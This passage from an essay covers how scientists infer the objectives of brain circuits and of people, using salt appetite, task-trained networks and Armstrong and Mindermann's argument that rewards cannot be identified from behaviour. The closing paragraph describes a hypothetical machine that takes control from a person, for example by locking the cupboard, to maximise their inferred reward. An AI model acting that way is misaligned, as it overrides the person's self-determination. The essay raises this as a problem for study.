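In 2020, Aran Nayebi and colleagues tested whether scientists could identify a learning rule by observing a network as it learned. They simulated many artificial networks and found that statistics of the networks' activity and connections could distinguish several classes of rule. Bredenberg and Savin cite this work as a sign that learning from correct answers and learning without them may have distinguishable effects. Other pairs of goals are harder to separate. For example, some synapses seem to keep a neuron's excitatory and inhibitory inputs in balance, but the balance might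 be a by-product of learning to predict sensory input.

Correctly identifying a circuit's learning rule may reveal little about what the circuit is for. Oja's rule would make one neuron respond to the main variation in a set of smells and another to the main variation in a set of sounds. The two neurons would share a statistical objective, but one might help an animal find food and the other help it avoid predators. The approach also assumes that learning reduces a single quantity. Bredenberg and Savin mention Hopfield networks, which store memories as stable patterns of activity and whose learning rule is useful because of the patterns it creates. They also suggest that different parts of the brain may have different objectives, in which case improving one could worsen another.

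### Hard tasks and few solutions

When researchers train an artificial network, they know its objective because they chose it. If a network trained on some task comes to resemble a brain internally, the resemblance might be evidence that the brain has the same task. Lehky and Sejnowski's network for shading was an early case in which this inference looked risky.

The approach became popular after 2014, when Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared deep networks with recordings from monkeys. These networks, which process an image through a series of layers, had learned to classify photographs without being trained on neural data. Their later layers still predicted the responses of neurons in higher visual areas at least as well as models fitted to the recordings did. Researchers later found that the early layers of such networks predicted the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex more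 accurately than sparse coding did.

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, explain this success with their contravariance principle, which holds that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has. They call one task harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second. For example, suppose a network has to answer yes or no to images of three pixels, each black or white. There are eight such images. A task that specifies the right answers for only two of them has 2⁶, or 64, solutions, because the network can answer either way on the other six, while a task that specifies all eight answers has only one solution.

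If brains and artificial networks both solve a hard problem, such as recognising a thousand kinds of object from any angle, they are more likely to solve it in similar ways. Cao and Yamins therefore recommend training networks on difficult, realistic tasks. A network that only has to distinguish two simple shapes on a grey background could succeed in many ways that are unrelated to how the brain works.

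The principle is true by definition, as Cao and Yamins say, but it limits what a system does more directly than how the system does it. There may be only one correct set of answers to the eight images, but many different circuits could produce it. Whether a task also restricts the circuits is an empirical question. Cao and Yamins accept that it sometimes will not, for instance if a structure results from an accident of evolutionary history.

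Inferring a brain's task from its match with a trained network also requires the premise that a system with a different task would probably look different. Cao and Yamins compare the inference to the discovery of the structure of DNA. The pattern of spots in X-ray photographs was good evidence for the double helix because a double helix would probably produce it and a very different structure probably would not. The contravariance principle supports the claim that a system with the same hard task would probably look similar, but it does not support the premise about different tasks.

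To see how much the second claim matters, suppose a network trained to recognise objects has a 90 per cent chance of matching the brain recordings. If networks trained on other tasks have only a 10 per cent chance, a match multiplies the odds in favour of object recognition over the other tasks by nine. If they have an 80 per cent chance, a match multiplies those odds by only 1.125.

Cao and Yamins count a network's match to neural recordings as evidence only if it is substantially better than the match for various controls. They report that untrained networks, shallower networks and layers that correspond to the wrong brain area all predicted the recordings less well. These results are convincing evidence that training and depth matter. A control network that differs only in its objective bears most directly on the goal.

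### Comparing many networks

Colin Conwell and colleagues made this comparison in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation in brains and machines* (2024). They tested how well 224 networks could predict brain scans of people looking at photographs, and compared sets of networks that differed in one respect but were otherwise as similar as possible. Networks with different objectives, such as recognising altered versions of the same picture or matching pictures with captions, predicted the scans about equally well, as did networks with very different architectures. Training images made the largest difference.

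On this evidence, a network's good match with the visual cortex does little to show which of these objectives the cortex has. Conwell and colleagues suggest this may be because the standard ways of comparing networks with brains are too flexible. Researchers usually predict each brain response from a weighted sum of the activity of a network's units. Suppose one network has units for features a and b, while a second has units for a + b and a − b. Because a is half the sum of a + b and a − b, and b is half their difference, any weighted sum of the first network's units is also a weighted sum of the second's. The two networks can therefore fit the brain equally well, even though their individual units respond to different things. A stricter comparison might distinguish networks that this method cannot.

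Grid cells fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. Several groups trained networks on path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements, and found units that behaved like grid cells. This suggested that grid cells are what a system develops when its task is path integration. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks with different settings. Most learned the task, but only about a tenth of those developed anything like grid cells. Whether they did depended heavily on details such as how the researchers coded the positions the network had to report, and the codes that produced grid-like units had features with little biological support.

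Cao and Yamins could reply that path integration is so easy that it has many solutions, especially for a large network. They recommend networks that are only just big enough for their task. That reply would explain why so many networks performed the task without grid cells, but it would also make the earlier matches weak evidence about the task. Grid cells may still be for path integration in animals, since a brain has to meet many demands that the networks did not. But nearly all the networks that lacked grid cells had the same task as those that developed them, so the task alone cannot explain the difference.

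## From a brain model to what a person wants

Even if scientists used one of these methods to learn for certain what a circuit in a person's brain was for, they might still not know what the person wanted. Salt appetite is a good test case because biologists understand its purpose unusually well.

Animals need sodium, which they lose in urine and sweat. In the 1930s Curt Richter removed rats' adrenal glands, which make a hormone that helps the kidneys retain sodium, and found that the rats then survived only if they ate more salt. Krause and Sakai (2007), in *Richter and Sodium Appetite*, credit him with revealing an innate mechanism that keeps salt and water in balance.

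Rats don't have to learn that salt will help them. In 2014, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge worked with rats that had never lacked salt. Whenever a small stick popped out of the wall, a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth, and the rats soon learned to dread the stick. The experimenters then injected the rats with chemicals that produce the feeling of severe salt deprivation. The rats almost immediately ran to the stick and gnawed it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes infers in *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* that the rat's brain must contain an innate rule, "if I'm salt-deprived, then eating salt is good".

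### Four objectives and a bag of crisps

A person with plenty of sodium in their body might open a bag of crisps even though their doctor has warned them about their blood pressure and, on reflection, they agree that they should eat less salt. Whether the snack counts as a success or a failure depends on which objective we use.

| Objective | What it favours | Result of eating the crisps |
|---|---|---|
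| What selection favoured | Survival and reproduction | Probably little difference |
| What the circuit is for | Keeping sodium in balance | Failure, since the body had enough |
| What the person wants | Crisps | Success |
| What the person endorses | A low-salt diet | Failure |

A biologist who wants to infer the circuit's purpose from selection needs a claim about how the circuit helped ancestors survive. Such a claim is fairly easy to make for salt, because an animal that runs out of sodium dies. But rats that lack sodium generally consume far more salt than they have lost, and rats that have enough sodium consume it too. One biologist might call this poor regulation, while another might say the circuit is for taking salt whenever it is available, which would have been sensible where salt was scarce.

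Inferring what a person wants from the circuit's purpose requires a theory of motivation. Kidneys also regulate sodium, but we don't infer what a person wants from what their kidneys do. A person can want crisps without knowing that salt contains sodium. Experience also changes what an animal wants. Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues (2014), in *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline*, report that one drink of very salty water weakened salt appetite in adult rats.

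An experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, which Byrnes also describes, shows that an animal can need something without wanting it. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters later tested them when they were thirsty and not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. Rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty strongly preferred the lever. The other rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. They needed water and knew how to get it, but they had not learned to want sugar water when thirsty.

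The last step, from wanting to endorsing, is a choice between conflicting wants. The person wants crisps and also wants to stay healthy. Saying that they *really* want to stay healthy gives one of these wants authority over the other. Measuring the strength of the craving would not justify this, because people can reject even their strongest cravings.

A theorist might try to avoid these steps by treating fitness as the ultimate objective behind all the others. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) doubts that any single objective of this kind covers all intelligence, and thinks the ability to create new objectives may be an important feature of human intelligence. For instance, someone might give up crisps for Lent, for reasons unrelated to sodium.

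### One behaviour, three explanations

Perhaps we could ignore the circuit's purpose and infer the person's objective from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning does this, usually by assuming that people choose what is best for them, apart from random errors. But people also make systematic errors, such as giving in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without assuming how rational a person is.

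They divide a person into a reward R and a planner p. The reward scores each action in each situation. The planner, which includes all the person's biases, turns the reward into a policy π, which gives the person's action in every situation:

p(R) = π

They also make the problem as easy as possible by supposing that the observer already knows the entire policy. Suppose, for example, that a person always chooses crisps over carrots in the evening and always leaves salt out of their porridge in the morning. At least three explanations fit:

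- **A perfect planner.** It always picks the action with the highest reward. The reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation, and 0 for anything else.
- **An anti-rational planner.** It always picks the action with the lowest reward. The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
- **An indifferent planner.** It produces the person's actions whatever the reward is. The reward is 0 for everything.

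All three explanations predict the crisps and the plain porridge, but the first implies that the person has never made a mistake, the second that they have never done anything right, and the third that nothing matters to them.

More ordinary explanations also have opposites. Suppose we think someone wants to be healthy but sometimes gives in to cravings. If we reverse the sign of every reward, and replace the planner with one that treats each reward as the original planner treated its negative, the two changes cancel out. The new explanation describes a person who wants to be ill and usually fails, but it predicts exactly the same behaviour. Any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as a case of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

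This problem is harder than the trade-off between prior and loss, where an experimenter could tell the optimist from the pessimist by fixing the odds of danger. No new experiment would help here, because the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible one.

Not knowing what a person wants would be a serious problem for a machine that had to act for them. Suppose a kitchen robot has to decide whether to salt a person's meal, and each option could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to that person. If the robot salts the meal, the salted meal might be worth −1 when a plain one would have been worth 1, a shortfall of 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected shortfall is at most 1. It can't guarantee a smaller expected shortfall, because favouring either option makes the worst case worse. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem to the same effect: whatever a machine does,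 some possible reward would make its shortfall at least half the largest shortfall possible.

### Why simplicity does not help

A natural response is that the three explanations are contrived, and that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Their argument runs as follows:

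1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can get the person's policy by applying one to the other. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
2. The three explanations need only the policy and a few more instructions, such as "give 1 for doing this". They are therefore about as short as any explanation can be.
3. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes only a few instructions, so a sensible explanation and its opposite are about equally simple.
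4. A sensible explanation has to say which of the person's actions are mistakes and how bad they are. This probably takes much more information than the policy contains.

For example, suppose the shortest program for everything a person does is a million bits long, each of the three explanations needs another hundred bits, and a sensible one needs another ten thousand. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, the sensible explanation is 2^9,900 times less probable than any of the three.

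The first three steps are proved, assuming a reasonable programming language. One could invent a language that expressed the sensible explanation as a single symbol, but only by deciding beforehand which explanation was sensible. The fourth step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples such as an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. To explain this as a bias, one has to specify how large it is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also note that people have tried and failed for thousands of years to find a simple theory of human rationality.

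A few basic wants and a good theory of learning might explain a great deal of behaviour, which may lead some readers to doubt the conjecture. But such a theory would also shorten the program for the policy, and therefore the three explanations, so a sensible explanation could be about as simple as they are but not much simpler. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help the sensible explanation either, because the indifferent planner takes hardly any longer to run than the policy.

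Another response, in the spirit of resource-rational analysis, is to treat apparent biases as the best use of limited resources in the environment where people evolved. When salt was rare, eating any salty food they could find may have been an excellent policy. Armstrong and Mindermann think such an analysis would be extremely difficult to carry out, and point out that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. It might explain very well why a person eats crisps, but it would leave out their reasons for wanting to give them up.

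### What a brain model adds

Armstrong and Mindermann's three explanations all match a person's behaviour, but not all of them match how the brain works. If a brain model showed one signal rising with the need for sodium and affecting many different choices, we could reject the idea that the brain just stores an action for each situation. A good enough model might let us exclude many planners this way.

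Armstrong and Mindermann describe a case where this kind of evidence would help. Alice is playing poker against Bob, and only one pair of cards could beat her hand. She could fold and let Bob win, but she calls, so they compare hands. If she wants money, she has probably worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to have that pair. But she may be in love with Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, in which case she has concluded from his confident play that he has it. The two rewards are exact opposites and lead to the same action. Someone who could read Alice's algorithm would see whether she estimated her chances of winning from the cards and called if they were above a half, or from Bob's manner and called if they were below a half.

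However, this works only if the variable called "probability of winning" represents the probability of winning. Alice's programmer could confirm that it does, but nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain. Suppose that a neuron fires faster the saltier a food is, and that a later stage picks whichever food produces the fastest firing. We could call the firing rate "value" and say that the person is choosing the best food, or call it "harm" and say that the person is choosing the worst. As with Shagrir's logic gates, changing the label doesn't change the wiring. Calling it "harm" would be perverse, mainly because we assume that people usually seek what they value and avoid what they think will harm them.

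There can also be real disagreement about labels. Suppose that a person's brain adds 5 to the score for eating crisps because they taste good, subtracts 3 because of the doctor's warning, and chooses to eat if the total is above zero. The total is 2, so the person eats. We could describe this in at least three ways:

| Description | Value of eating crisps | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| The person wants crisps, and anxiety about health gets in the way | 5 | −3 |
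| The person wants to be healthy, and a craving gets in the way | −3 | 5 |
| The person wants both, and weighs them up | 2 | None |

The brain model is useful for predicting the effects of a change. If a drug blocked the craving, the total would be −3 and the person would stop eating. All three descriptions give this prediction, but they differ on whether the drug would help the person. Answering that question with the model requires first deciding which signal represents what the person values, and that decision is itself a goal attribution.

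Knowing what the circuits were for would help a little. If the salt circuit behaved as if sodium were low when it wasn't, we could say it had made an error. It still wouldn't follow that the person's craving was a bias, since they might love salty food and be glad they did. And both signals might come from circuits that were working perfectly.

### Proposals to read objectives from the brain

Some researchers hope that neuroscience can help give AI systems suitable goals. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) propose inferring the brain's loss functions, the quantities its learning reduces, and place this work at Marr's computational level. They consider three approaches: finding the training objectives that make artificial networks resemble the brain, inferring rewards from behaviour and from the brain's reward circuits, and cataloguing drives that evolved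 long ago. They argue that an AI with homeostatic drives, which weaken as an animal satisfies them, would be safer than one that pursued a single quantity without limit. Salt appetite is one such drive, since salt that is delicious to a deprived rat can disgust a rat that has had enough.

Inferring what a person wants from a model of their brain has acknowledged difficulties. Scores for how well artificial networks predict activity in the visual system have stayed roughly flat for six years. In one study, a network trained to predict the next word and a network trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting the brain responses of people listening to podcasts. These people spoke only English, so the translation network's success does not show that their brains had the objective of translating German.

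The reward circuits may be more informative. Neurons that release dopamine seem to signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and what it got. In a simple model,

error = reward + value of the next situation − value of the present situation

where "value" means the future reward that the animal expects. A researcher who measured the error could rearrange this to find the reward. If the error is 3 and the values of the present and next situations are 2 and 0, the reward is 5. But if the researcher overestimates the present value as 4, the answer becomes 7. Mineault and colleagues add that dopamine signals vary from neuron to neuron, depend on the animal's internal state and change over time.

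The best evidence for their approach may come from songbirds. A young bird memorises its tutor's song and compares its own attempts with it. Its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when it sings better than expected, and fire less when it sings worse. So recordings can reveal a standard that the bird learned and uses to judge its own singing. Such a standard is closer to human objectives than a hunger for salt is. But a person may have several such standards, and recording them all would not show which one the person would endorse.

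Mineault and colleagues want to copy only the desirable human rewards and discard any that lead to aggression, power-seeking or sycophancy. The reward circuits can't supply the standard for this selection, because they produce the undesirable rewards too.

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) make the more modest suggestion that an AI should start with a rough model of the values people share with other mammals and refine it by observing people, so that it needs fewer examples. They informally divide human values into three parts: these shared mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. For the mammalian part, they use a list of seven emotional systems by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. They explicitly deny that mammalian values and human values are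 the same.

In *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), Sarma and his co-authors call this division "simply one possible framing" and acknowledge major controversies in the underlying fields. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) likewise separates the reward systems that all mammals share from products of human deliberation. A low-salt diet is a product of deliberation, so a better account of mammalian emotion would not lead an AI to recommend one.

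Starting with a rough model is reasonable if observation can correct it. But observation can't change the relative probability of two explanations that predict exactly the same behaviour. If the AI starts out thinking that a person is three times as likely to want health and be weak-willed as to want illness and be incompetent, it will think the same after watching a million meals. The initial model would then permanently favour some accounts of what people want over others.

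Byrnes's work relies on dividing the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, acquires its knowledge during an animal's life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits, such as the one for the rule about salt. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* praises this account and suggests that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions to train its cortex.

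In *Two paths forward*, Byrnes suggests finding the innate drives behind human social and moral intuitions, editing them to be "better" by our standards, and building them into AI systems. His reason, given in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, is that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AI systems probably can too. The plan doesn't require reading a particular person's wants from their brain, but someone has to decide which drives are better. Byrnes would probably leave out spite and the lust for power.

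He doesn't expect innate circuits to match English words such as "altruism" one to one. He also warns that an AI would differ from any human in its experience and probably in its drives, so its designers could not assume it would behave like a person. When he revised *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* in March 2025, he still described his accounts of social instincts as sketches of the kinds of algorithm to look for. His preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) addresses what he calls the symbol grounding problem. If the cortex learns all its concepts from scratch, an innate circuit needs a way to detect which learned pattern means, for example, that a friend is in pain. A scientist reading a brain model faces a similar problem, since the learned patterns have no labels.

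### Asking people

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that nobody can know what people want. We constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree. They infer that we must share what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and they hope that researchers can find a small set of such assumptions that is enough. These could do for people what the shoppers' rules did for the cash register. Three candidates are:

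- **Stated preferences.** People usually want what they say they want.
- **Regret.** A choice that someone later regrets was probably a mistake.
- **Considered endorsement.** What someone approves of after careful thought counts for more than what they happen to reach for.

Assumptions like these rule out many explanations. The perfect planner never makes a mistaken choice, the anti-rational planner makes only mistaken choices, and the indifferent planner has nothing to be mistaken about. So if a person regrets eating crisps on some evenings but not on others, and their regrets are accurate, none of the three explanations can be right.

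These reports need interpretation too. Saying "I want to eat less salt" is an action, so it is part of the policy, and each of the three planners can produce it. Comparing different kinds of report does not avoid the problem. If statements, regrets and endorsements are each right 70 per cent of the time, independently of one another, about whether someone wants a low-salt diet, all three will agree 37 per cent of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³). They will agree just as often if each is wrong 70 per cent of the time. Agreement is therefore good evidence only if we already assume that people are more often right than wrong about what they want.

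Few people would reject that assumption. The instability of people's reports is a more serious problem in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. For example, someone might endorse a stricter diet after answering questions about heart disease than after answering questions about favourite meals. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices between gambles were rational. The participants disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

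What a person endorses after careful thought also depends on what they know. In Addison's disease the adrenal glands fail, so patients lose sodium much as Richter's rats did, and many crave salt. A patient who doesn't yet know they have the disease might think carefully about the usual health advice, endorse a low-salt diet and become dangerously ill. The craving would be a better guide to what the patient would want if fully informed. A rule that endorsement always outweighs craving would be wrong, and a better rule would have to specify which facts the person needs to know.

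The comparison with the cash register fits decisions best. A shopkeeper who introduces a three-for-two offer is setting the register's task, not reporting a fact about it. Someone who resolves to eat less salt makes this one of their goals, whatever their brain was doing beforehand. A restaurant can respect that decision by leaving salt out of their meal, without a theory of their planner and reward. The comparison fits less well for questions such as whether the diet will make the person happy, because people can be wrong about that.

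Even a correct account of what someone endorses would not settle how to treat them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine that maximises a person's inferred reward can increase that reward by taking control away from the person whenever their choices are imperfect. If it classed the craving for crisps as a bias, it might lock the cupboard. They admit that their framework does not yet capture ideas like self-determination. A person who endorses a low-salt diet may also want to decide each evening whether to keep to it, and a machine would need to take both into account.
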